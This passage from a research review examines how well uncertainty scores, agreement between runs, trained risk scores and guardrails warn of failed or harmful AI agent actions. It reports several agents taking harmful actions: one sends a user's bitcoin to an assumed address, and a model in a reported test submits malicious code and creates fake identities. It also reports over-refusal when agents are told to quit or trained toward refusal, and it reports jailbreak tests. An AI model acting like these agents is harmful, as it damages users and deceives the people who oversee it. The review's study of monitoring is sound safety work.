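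Engineers could reverse the score if they knew its direction in advance, but the direction can change with the task. For gpt-4o-mini, the length-normalised probability of the least confident turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecoms tasks. A monitor validated on the shop tasks would therefore tend to give failed telecoms runs higher confidence than successful ones.

### Agreement between runs and self-assessment

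Bouchard and Chauhan got better results by comparing a run with three further runs of the same task, or by asking the model whether its run had succeeded. For each family of scores, the table takes the best score for each pair of model and task set:

| Family of scores | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC | Extra runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.73 | None |
| Self-assessment | 0.69 | 0.89 | None |
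| Agreement between action types | 0.71 | 0.85 | Three |
| Agreement between final messages | 0.60 | 0.83 | Three |
| Agreement as judged by another model | 0.69 | 0.87 | Three |

These averages are too favourable because they use the best score for each pair, which nobody would know in advance. Token probabilities still perform worse than self-assessment, even though they benefit most from this selection, with twelve scores to choose from rather than two.

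Self-assessment was most reliable on the function-calling tasks, where the probability of the answer "True" had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. On the airline tasks, the AUROCs ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. A model's success rate did not predict how well its self-assessment worked. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but their self-assessment AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66, respectively.

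Agreement between runs fails to warn of failed runs when an agent keeps making the same mistake. Across the customer-service tasks, the judge rated two successful runs equivalent 95% of the time, a success and a failure 22% of the time, and two failures 40% of the time. When an agent usually fails a task, most of the runs used for comparison are failures. A successful run will match about 22% of those failures and a failed run about 40%, so agreement is higher for the failed run. This probably explains the judge's AUROC of 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks, where the model succeeded only 11% of the time.

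The ranking of the families is also uncertain. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the difference was statistically clear for only one model. The 95% intervals typically extend about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, and about 0.17 in the eight pairs with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures.

Counting a run's turns predicted failure almost as well as the judge did. Longer runs fail more often, so Bouchard and Chauhan also ranked the customer-service runs by number of turns. Their figures give this ranking an average AUROC of about 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the judge, with its three extra runs, and 0.53 for the best single token-probability score on the same tasks. They did not test whether any uncertainty score adds information to the turn count, so it is hard to say how much of the better scores'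 success comes from detecting long runs.

### Agreement in 8,000 runs

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested agreement on stronger models and a simpler task. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for and read documents. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82–87% of its answers were correct, compared with 41–65% when they followed four or more.

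The table shows how well three signals predicted wrong answers. The last two columns use only 100 of the questions, and the first AUROC column uses the best agreement measure for each model:

| Model | Correct answers | AUROC, agreement between full runs | AUROC, agreement on second action | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
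| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |

Low agreement between full runs is a weak warning of failure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best rule flagged 64% of the wrong answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to accept. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for three of the models, which then answered 54–62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Three runs cost $0.03–0.15 per question.

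The signal was weakest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model. It followed at most two different paths across runs in 61% of its errors, compared with 25% for Llama. If stronger models are generally more consistent, comparing their runs will catch fewer of their mistakes.

Some of the signal also comes from how difficult the question is. Mehta found that adjusting for difficulty weakened the link between consistency and accuracy for three models and removed it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recommends separating these effects. An AUROC calculated within each task compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so difficulty cannot affect it. A stricter version compares only confidence stated at the same step of the same task, because confidence may also rise as a run nears its end.

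In their main tests, Bouchard and Chauhan scored one reference run per task and Mehta scored one majority answer per question, so both studies compared only different tasks and could not calculate these within-task figures. Their scores might help decide which tasks to give to a person, but the results don't show that the scores distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Robot monitors have the same problem on the LIBERO benchmark.

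### Resampling only the next action

A monitor meant to stop an action must score it before the agent carries it out. Bouchard and Chauhan ran one test that comes close to measuring next-action entropy. At each of the 647 decisions in gpt-4o-mini's 50 airline runs, they sampled five alternative next actions without executing them. The score was the share of samples that chose the same named action as the original run. The best version of this score had an AUROC of 0.588.

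This figure is too imprecise to show whether the method works at all. Only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded, and intervals for other scores on these runs extend about 0.2 in each direction. For the same reason, the test doesn't prove that complete runs are more informative. The judge's comparison of complete runs scored only 0.65 for this model on these tasks.

The samples also varied little, and 92% matched the original action. Like the overlap score for complete runs, this score does not account for the details of each action. An agent can also be confident in each step of a plan based on a misreading of the airline's rules.

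Mehta's results support the same conclusion with more models. Agreement on the second action predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.60, which is close to guessing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that 60% of first divergences between runs of tool-calling agents came within the first two steps, and suggests comparing the first one or two tool calls with a reference run as a low-overhead way to monitor an agent. Such a monitor would detect unusual behaviour, but Mehta's figures suggest that it would predict failure poorly, because different opening searches can lead to the same correct answer.

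Action-chunk entropy, a similar computation for robot policies, predicts failure better. One likely reason is that its samples cover several future steps of movement, whereas an agent's next action is often a routine message.

### Why the best signals come late

Agreement between runs can be measured only after the runs finish. Agents can assess their own confidence at any point, but in research tasks these assessments are informative only near the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents to state their confidence at every step while they searched the web for answers to difficult questions. The agents used five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. At the last step, stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any token-probability score averaged above 0.60, and 90% of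 the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining several scores didn't help.

Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes of direction. On one benchmark, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and it switched an average of 8.5 times per run. Confidence before a switch applies to a line of search that the agent will soon abandon. In one example, the agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% after the fourth search led to the right person. A monitor with a threshold of 60% would have stopped the run just before it succeeded.

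The same threshold can therefore be useful at the end of a run but nearly useless in the middle. Halfway through, an alarm raised whenever confidence was below 90% caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the alarms were correct. That is hardly better than raising an alarm on every run, which would be correct 62% of the time because 62% of runs failed. At the end, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the alarms were correct.

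Li and colleagues also compared two responses to low confidence. The agent either stopped to reconsider during the run, or finished and started again if its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

Restarting is safe for these tasks because searching and reading web pages change nothing, but it cannot undo a payment or restore a deleted file. To use late signals for such actions, engineers could run the agent on a copy of the system and apply the changes only after the check. However, they often cannot test messages to real people or calls to outside services this way.

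Signals from earlier in a run predicted failure better in tasks where actions have lasting effects. Li and colleagues tested three models on 89 command-line tasks, and confidence stated halfway through had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. The agents also changed direction less often in these tasks. Once an agent has edited files, its later steps depend on those edits, so its confidence is more likely to be about the plan it will finish with. This is encouraging for safety because a monitor most needs to prevent lasting changes. But the result covers only three models, and runs are still labelled by whether the whole task succeeded or failed.

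Stated confidence was close to guessing as a predictor of failure in Mehta's tests, but it was a strong predictor at the end of Li and colleagues' runs. An answer to Li and colleagues' questions must meet many conditions, so an agent may be able to tell that it has not found a match. It may have less reason to doubt a wrong answer on HotpotQA.

Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also propose measuring calibration at checkpoints along a run. They argue that a monitor needs to estimate whether intervening now would change the outcome, rather than the chance of failure. For example, if a run is likely to fail because the database lacks the necessary information, stopping to reconsider achieves nothing.

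### Uncertainty inherited from earlier turns

Sometimes an agent is certain about its current action only because it has already made an uncertain choice. Suppose a refund request matches two customers called J. Smith, and the agent picks one at random without asking. Before the run, the refund was equally likely to go to either customer, so its entropy was 1 bit. Once the agent has picked a customer, the entropy of the refund action is zero, so a monitor that measures uncertainty only at that action would not stop it.

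Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. If Yₜ is the decision at step t, then

H(Yₜ) = H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁) + I(Yₜ ; Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

The first term on the right is the new uncertainty in the current decision, which remains even when the earlier decisions are known. The second is the uncertainty inherited from the earlier decisions, measured by their mutual information with the current one. In the refund example, the first term is zero and the second is 1 bit.

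Calculating the second term exactly would require exploring every branch the run could have taken. UProp instead samples several possible decisions at each step, continues with one of them, and measures how far the others differ from it in meaning. Because it continues with only one, the number of samples grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than exponentially. The more the alternatives differ, the more uncertainty the step passes on. In the refund example, the samples at the first step would include both customers, so the later refund would get a high uncertainty score.

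Duan and colleagues tested UProp on operating-system tasks and on questions that require several searches, with models including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. Its AUROC was 2.3–11% higher than when existing single-answer methods were applied to each step. However, an agent that always picks the same wrong customer passes on no uncertainty. UProp also assumes the agent's decisions fully determine what it observes next, so it leaves out uncertainty from users and tools.

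Other attempts to carry uncertainty forward have been less successful. Bouchard and Chauhan gave extra weight to uncertain steps where the conversation had drifted from the original request. On the customer-service tasks, the best of the resulting scores had an average AUROC of 0.43, worse than guessing. They had adapted an earlier method to data it was not designed for, and they did not test UProp.

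### Users, tools and questions

An agent's token probabilities do not cover the responses of users and tools, which Oh and colleagues identify as a difficulty specific to agents. One possible solution is to have the agent's own model estimate how predictable these responses are, but Oh and colleagues found that its estimates for a simulated customer's messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. An agent's probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for the uncertainty of the user or tool.

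Agents can resolve early uncertainty by asking questions, but a score that simply averages uncertainty over turns still penalises the run for it. Falling uncertainty doesn't show that the agent has solved the problem. Oh and colleagues found that, in telecoms tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

Their own tests used GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the same type of shop and telecoms tasks. AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 for token entropy and from 0.52 to 0.69 for stated confidence. The 0.66 came from Kimi-K2.5 on the telecoms tasks, where it failed only 3.5% of the time, so that figure rests on a handful of failures. Using a larger model did not make token probabilities reliable in these tests.

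High entropy may also mean just that several actions are acceptable, as it can with robots. Labels for individual turns would help researchers separate harmless choices from mistakes, but Oh and colleagues found them in only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks they surveyed.

### Coding agents

In *GRUET*, Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested ten existing uncertainty scores on coding agents built from nine models with up to 35 billion parameters. Averaged over turns, the scores had mean AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58. Their own method samples several chains of reasoning at a turn, merges steps with the same meaning, and measures how much the resulting graph branches. It reached 0.75 when they resampled every turn and 0.66 when they resampled only the first.

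The first-turn version is one of the few scores here that a monitor could compute before the agent has changed anything. It may mostly measure the difficulty of the task, since little else has happened by then, but that could be enough to decide which tasks need supervision. Asking the agent for its chance of success before it starts may not be enough. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted an average 99% chance of success before attempting 100 difficult programming tasks, but completed only 22% of them. Its predictions were so high that they left almost no room to rank the tasks.

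*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) acts on the score. Before the agent runs the code it has written, a small gate predicts whether that action will cause an error. If an error seems likely, the agent makes a new plan. On two benchmarks, this cut the rate of execution errors by 6–8 percentage points and average token use by 14–19%. So a warning before a single action can be accurate enough to be useful, at least when the failure is immediate and easy to define. But the gate isn't designed to stop a command that deletes the wrong folder, because such a command usually runs without an error.

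Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's trained detector, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, predicted failures of a coding agent with an AUROC of 0.89, the highest figure for coding agents. It uses another language model to rate how abstract or detailed each part of the agent's reasoning is, and a classifier learns which patterns over a run tend to end in failure. The signal was not informative on a set of difficult science questions or on reasoning from a smaller model. Like SAFE for robots, the detector has to learn from runs whose outcomes are known.

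### Computer-use agents

For agents that operate a computer through its screen, as for robots, token entropy ignores the distance between possible actions. When an agent writes the coordinates of a click digit by digit, entropy can be the same whether the agent is unsure between horizontal positions 412 and 413, which are one pixel apart, or between 412 and 812, which are 400 pixels apart and may fall on different buttons. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) proposes an entropy score that accounts for each digit's place value, and recommends it as a trigger for human review or a clarifying question, not as sufficient evidence that an agent is safe to use.

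*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares 27 uncertainty scores on single-click predictions by four open-weight agents, and eight of those scores on commercial models from three companies. Different kinds of score were reliable depending on the type of model, the information its provider made available, and whether wrong clicks landed near the target or far from it. Each test ends after one click, so late signals are not a problem, but the tests cannot show whether an uncertain click would have made the whole task fail.

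## Does uncertainty predict harmful actions as well as mistaken ones?

Uncertainty probably predicts harmful actions less well than mistaken ones, though few researchers have tested this directly. Most results concern missed goals, such as a robot not finishing its task or an agent giving a wrong answer. In the few tests of harm, uncertainty was somewhat predictive, but in the one direct comparison, a score trained to recognise danger did much better.

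### Confident or uncertain, safe or unsafe

Uncertainty depends on how a system chooses an action, and harm depends on what the action does to the world. They can combine in four ways:

| | Car | Robot | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and safe | Holds its lane on a sunny road | Puts a familiar block in its box | Opens the file that the user wants summarised |
| Confident and unsafe | Crosses the edge of the road because its map wrongly shows road there | Picks up an object that its instruction told it to leave alone | Deletes the wrong folder after misreading the request |
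| Uncertain and safe | Stays in its lane in snow while its networks disagree about the exact angle | Can pass a box on either side, with plenty of room on both | Hesitates between two wordings of the same question |
| Uncertain and unsafe | Drifts towards the verge in fog while its networks disagree | Wavers over opening its gripper while holding a glass | Picks one of two matching customers and refunds the wrong one |

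An uncertainty monitor flags actions the system is uncertain about and not those it is confident about, whether or not they are harmful. It can therefore detect harm only to the extent that the system tends to be more uncertain about harmful actions than about harmless ones.

A car that leaves the road has made a mistake that is also dangerous, but the harm from a robot arm's mistake depends on what it is holding and who is nearby. A robot that drops a wooden block only fails its task, while one that drops a full kettle could also scald someone. Action-chunk entropy could be the same in both cases, because it measures only how scattered the planned gripper positions are.

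A software agent can do harm even when it succeeds. If a user asks for more disk space and the agent deletes the only copy of some photographs, the command frees the space, and the agent may have been certain throughout. The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the deletion, and the delete command looks the same whether or not a backup exists. The scoring rules in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) treat deleting a non-critical cloud file as mild harm, since the user can usually restore it, and sending a large sum to the wrong account as severe harm.

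Recent models can also complete tasks unsafely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran GPT-5.6-Terra on simulated household tasks. It completed 97.5% of them, but the benchmark confirmed only 27.5% of the runs as both successful and safe. Excluding runs with inconclusive safety checks raises the latter figure only to 29.4%.

An uncertainty monitor can be much better at catching mistakes than at catching harm, because some harmful actions are not mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 100 of which are mistakes, and the monitor flags 80 of the mistakes and 90 of the 900 correct actions. Suppose also that 20 of the actions are harmful, of which 10 are mistakes and 10 are correct steps towards a harmful result. If the monitor flags mistakes and correct actions at the same rates when they are harmful, it catches 8 of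 the harmful mistakes and 1 of the harmful correct steps. It then catches 80% of all mistakes but 45% of harmful actions, and only 9 of its 170 alarms are for harmful actions.

### Entropy of refusals and harmful answers

Some evidence that entropy carries safety information comes from chat models. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, tested four models with 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it has been trained to refuse. They computed the entropy of each token and averaged it over the response. All four models had lower average entropy when they refused than when they gave a harmful answer:

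| Model | Average entropy, refusals | Average entropy, harmful answers | Best possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.74 |

The last column follows from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Shen and colleagues report for each model. Here, the statistic is the largest gap, at any threshold, between recall for harmful answers and the false alarm rate for refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap is 0.569, which gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.569) / 2, or 0.78. Even the threshold that best separates these responses would therefore misclassify many of them.

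Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. The model is trained on refusals many times, so it learns a limited set of them and gives their words high probability. A successful jailbreak makes the model write something it has been trained on much less. Within responses, entropy was lowest for words that describe a risk and highest for words that signal willingness to help.

They used this link between low entropy and refusal to train models rather than to raise alarms. Rewarding Llama 3.1 8B for low-entropy responses increased the share of jailbreaks it resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%, averaged over 20 types of attack. Rewarding high entropy instead reduced the share to 72.1%. Models that received too much training for low entropy began to refuse some harmless questions.

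These results provide little evidence about how an entropy alarm would perform in ordinary use. Shen and colleagues compared harmful answers with refusals, but most of what a chat model writes is neither. A helpful answer about cooking can vary much more than a stock refusal, so a high-entropy alarm might mostly detect that the model is answering rather than refusing.

The pattern may not extend to agents' actions either. Tool calls have a fixed format, and an agent may have had as much practice writing delete commands as any other kind. Safety training is also less likely to make the model uncertain when an innocent request, such as tidying a folder, leads it to delete the wrong files than when a jailbreak asks for something it was trained to refuse.

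### Entropy against a trained risk score

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared entropy with a score trained to recognise danger, using models that take both images and text. In one example, a user sends a photograph of bleach and an acid-based toilet cleaner and asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. The request is unclear about whether to use one product or both, and mixing them releases toxic chlorine gas. A model that assumes the user wants to use both may calculate the quantities with little uncertainty.

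Their system, SAFE-PRO, scores each step of the model's reasoning and asks the user a question if the score is high. The score has two parts:

- **Predictive entropy** is measured here by the average negative log probability of the tokens in the step, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is high when the model writes words it considered unlikely.
- **The risk score** comes from a small network that reads the model's internal activations. It learned from pairs of continuations with the same beginning, one of which led to a safe answer and the other to an unsafe one.

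The risk score separated safe from unsafe steps in held-out continuations with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.612 for predictive entropy.

The comparison gives the risk score an advantage, because it was trained on the same kind of examples and entropy had no training. The labels are also rough, because every step in an unsafe continuation counts as unsafe, even early steps that may be harmless. This probably lowers both figures. The steps are also pieces of reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter model, not tool calls.

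Cai and colleagues argue that entropy is a poor predictor of harmful actions because it doesn't distinguish doubt about wording from doubt about a dangerous assumption. A model may be uncertain which of two equally safe phrasings to use, yet confident in a decision to mix dangerous chemicals.

They also built versions of the whole system that used only one of the two signals:

| Signal | Dialogues with an unsafe outcome | Questions per safely completed dialogue | Harmless requests refused |
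|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 30.8% | 2.05 | 31.9% |
| Risk score only | 21.5% | 0.48 | 24.3% |
| Both | 15.8% | 0.62 | 19.7% |

The first column covers dialogues in which the simulated user had a dangerous intention, and the last covers a separate set of harmless requests that look risky. The entropy-only version asked the most questions and had the most unsafe outcomes. But the combined system did better than the risk score alone, which suggests that entropy helps. The signal also affected how each version was trained, so the table doesn't isolate its value as a runtime alarm.

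Combining the signals leaves a gap, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. SAFE-PRO asks a question when

0.5 × entropy + 0.5 × risk ≥ 0.65

If a step has the maximum risk of 1 but an entropy of 0, its score is 0.5 and the system doesn't ask a question. A step with the maximum entropy needs a risk of only 0.3 to trigger a question. If the weights were 0.3 for entropy and 0.7 for risk, the confident but dangerous step would score 0.7 and trigger a question. But giving more weight to risk can cause more interruptions.

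### Telling agents to quit when unsure

Bonagiri and colleagues tested whether agents behave more safely when told to quit if they lack the information to act safely. They used ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each of its 144 scenarios starts with a well-meant request that leaves out something important, and the simulator creates conditions that make a harmful mistake more likely.

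Twelve models (counting one model with and without extended reasoning as two) attempted the scenarios under three prompts. The standard prompt did not mention quitting. The second told the agent it could quit at any time, and the third told it that it must quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

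| Prompt and models | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to quit, all 12 models | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Instruction to quit, all 12 models | +0.40 | −0.03 |
| Instruction to quit, 6 proprietary models | +0.64 | −0.10 |
| Instruction to quit, 6 open-weight models | +0.15 | +0.04 |

The effect varied widely between models. With the instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o's safety score rose by 0.97, but its helpfulness fell by 0.31. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

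The safety gain is partly built into the scoring, because an agent that quits before doing anything risky gets the full safety score of 3, even if it quits every task immediately. The small loss of helpfulness is more informative, since it suggests that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. But every scenario leaves out important information, so quitting is a good response more often than it would be in ordinary work. The experiment doesn't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a clear and harmless request.

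Bonagiri and colleagues tested an instruction to be cautious. They did not compute an uncertainty score for the agents' actions, so their results do not test an entropy threshold. The instruction also explicitly mentions negative consequences, so an agent may have quit because an action looked dangerous rather than because it was unsure what to do.

One of their examples shows that noticing uncertainty may not be enough. A user asks an agent to send their entire bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent with permission to quit notices the ambiguity, assumes the first address is the main one and sends the money. The withdrawal command itself may involve almost no uncertainty, as with the refund to one of two customers called J. Smith. The agent with the explicit instruction stops and asks.

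Agents have also taken harmful actions outside simulators. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to get it approved. AISI did not measure the model's uncertainty, so it is unclear whether an entropy monitor would have raised an alarm.

### Estimating the chance of harm

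Some monitors estimate the probability of harm instead of measuring uncertainty about the action. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe one that works for both cars and household agents:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a robot that cooks, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is a symbolic state, and the experts label some of these states unsafe.
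2. Engineers record runs and count how often each state leads to each other state. In the stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from the starting state, or 16.8%.
3. These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.
4. During a new run, the monitor identifies the current state and calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe one. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

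With few recorded runs, a dangerous transition may never have occurred, and the chain would treat it as impossible. The household version therefore adds one to the count of every transition that could physically happen:

probability of moving from i to j = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states.

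The resulting probability of harm can rank states differently from entropy. Suppose a robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. It switches the stove off with probability 0.7, which ends the task safely, and leaves the room with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and stays away too long with probability 0.2. If a is the chance of eventual harm from inside the kitchen and b is the chance from outside, then

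a = 0.3b

b = 0.2 + 0.8a

Solving these gives a ≈ 0.08 and b ≈ 0.26. The chance of staying safe is 92% in the kitchen and 74% outside, so a monitor with a threshold of 90% intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. The entropy of the next state is higher in the kitchen (0.88 bits) than outside (0.72 bits), so an entropy monitor would rate the kitchen as more alarming even though it is safer.

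Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a simulator with Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Seven scenarios ended in a collision or a traffic violation, such as failing to stop in time at a red light. The table shows how early the warnings came:

| Required chance of staying safe | False alarm rate on safe runs | Median warning | Range of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
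| 30% | 0% | 6.2 seconds | 0.01–15.8 seconds |
| 50% | 75% | 9.3 seconds | 0.01–23.0 seconds |
| 70% | 100% | 15.8 seconds | 0.8–38.7 seconds |

The monitor raised an alarm before every violation, but at the strictest threshold it also raised one in every safe run, so its 38.7-second warning has little practical value. At the threshold with no false alarms, it gave less than one second of warning in three of the seven scenarios.

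The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90%, only 2.6% of runs were unsafe, but completion fell to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold worked better overall, with 14.1% of runs unsafe and 47.7% of tasks completed. Stopping the agent at a 50% threshold was worse than the warning on both measures, with 21.4% of runs unsafe and 41.1% of tasks completed.

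The same calculation therefore works for two very different systems, but engineers must write a new set of states for each. ProbGuard can detect only the harms that these states describe. If the states don't record whether a file has a backup, ProbGuard cannot tell a harmless deletion from a disastrous one. An uncertainty score doesn't require a list of harms, but it also doesn't indicate which outcomes are harmful.

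The probabilities may also be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues ran each scenario 30 times, but by their own analysis they needed at least 185 runs to be 95% confident that an estimate was within 10 percentage points of the true value. A Markov chain predicts from the current state alone, so it can miss a danger that depends on something the agent did earlier, unless the experts included that in the state.

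### When predicting harm doesn't help

Instead of counting past transitions, a predictive guardrail asks a language model what a proposed action will lead to. This avoids the need to build a chain for every task. Zhao and colleagues compared agents with no guardrail, agents that could consult one if they chose, and agents whose actions the guardrail could block. They used a set of digital office tasks and a set of simulated household tasks. The table compares results without a guardrail and with one that could block actions:

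| Agent | Safety score, digital tasks (0–100) | Confirmed safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four agents on digital tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. It also used about six times as many tokens on digital tasks and three times as many on household ones. When consulting the guardrail was optional, two of the four agents became less safe on digital tasks.

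Monitors that estimate harm directly can also miss risks. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs and found that a model could have high overall accuracy but low recall, meaning that it missed many of the actual risks. Several models also missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action. Like an uncertainty monitor, a monitor that estimates harm can therefore give too little warning of dangers that develop over several steps.

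A guardrail can raise an agent's safety score without detecting danger. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the guardrail's predictions with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so tests of uncertainty monitors could control for this by comparing each monitor with one that stops the agent equally often but at random.

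Accurate information about the next action's result didn't solve the problem either. In another test, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and showed Qwen3.5-27B what happened. Its safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because the agent could still break rules later in the run.

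## What does miscalibration do to a monitor, and can it be repaired?

ProbGuard stops an agent when it estimates that the agent's chance of staying safe has fallen below 90%. Like any monitor with a probability threshold, it works as intended only if its estimates are accurate. If a robot reports a 90% chance of success in runs that succeed only 60% of the time, someone willing to accept one failure in ten will get four in ten.

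### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and success rate. Engineers sort past runs into bins by confidence and compare the two figures in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |success rateₘ − average confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of runs in bin m and N is the total. For example, 100 runs might look like this:

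| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Gap × share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points | 6 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30 points | 3 points |

The last column adds up to 15 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15. ECE measures the size of each gap but not its direction. Here every bin is overconfident, but an equally underconfident system would have the same ECE, even though overconfidence leads to missed failures and underconfidence to false alarms.

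Overconfidence is common in neural networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports ECEs typically between 4% and 10% on image and text classification. On one set of images with 100 categories, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older five-layer network, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the older network. A likely reason is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence.

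### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Suppose the engineers in the example want to stop every run with less than a 70% chance of success. Using its stated confidence, the monitor stops only the 10 runs in the bottom row and catches 7 of the 28 failures. If it reported the true success rates instead (85%, 60% and 30%), it would stop 40 runs and catch 19 failures, but the other 21 runs it stopped would have succeeded. An underconfident monitor that reported 65%, 50% and 30% would stop every run.

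All three monitors rank the runs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, about 0.72. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged but changes which runs fall below a fixed threshold.

Overconfidence can also delay an alarm. Suppose an alarm is set to sound when a run's estimated chance of success falls to 70%. If the true chance starts at 90% and drops by 10 points per second, the alarm should sound after two seconds. If the monitor's estimate is 15 points too high from then on, the alarm sounds a second and a half later, which may be too late for a car that needs three seconds' notice.

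Engineers can avoid these problems by choosing the threshold based on scores from past runs rather than on what a score is supposed to mean, but this works only while the miscalibration stays the same.

### A miscalibrated robot in a crowd

To see how miscalibration affects a moving robot, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, introduced it deliberately. Their simulated wheeled robot had to travel 36 metres along a corridor among walking pedestrians. Twenty times a second, its planner generated 400 possible control sequences for the next two seconds, estimated the chance of a collision along each, and penalised or rejected the risky ones. The estimate depended on the robot's uncertainty about its own position and about where the pedestrians would walk. Serfling and colleagues made each of these either too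 small (overconfident) or too large (underconfident). These are the results in the most crowded corridor:

| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Runs that reached the goal | Travel time | Predicted collision risk | Actual collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too small | Too large | 47% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
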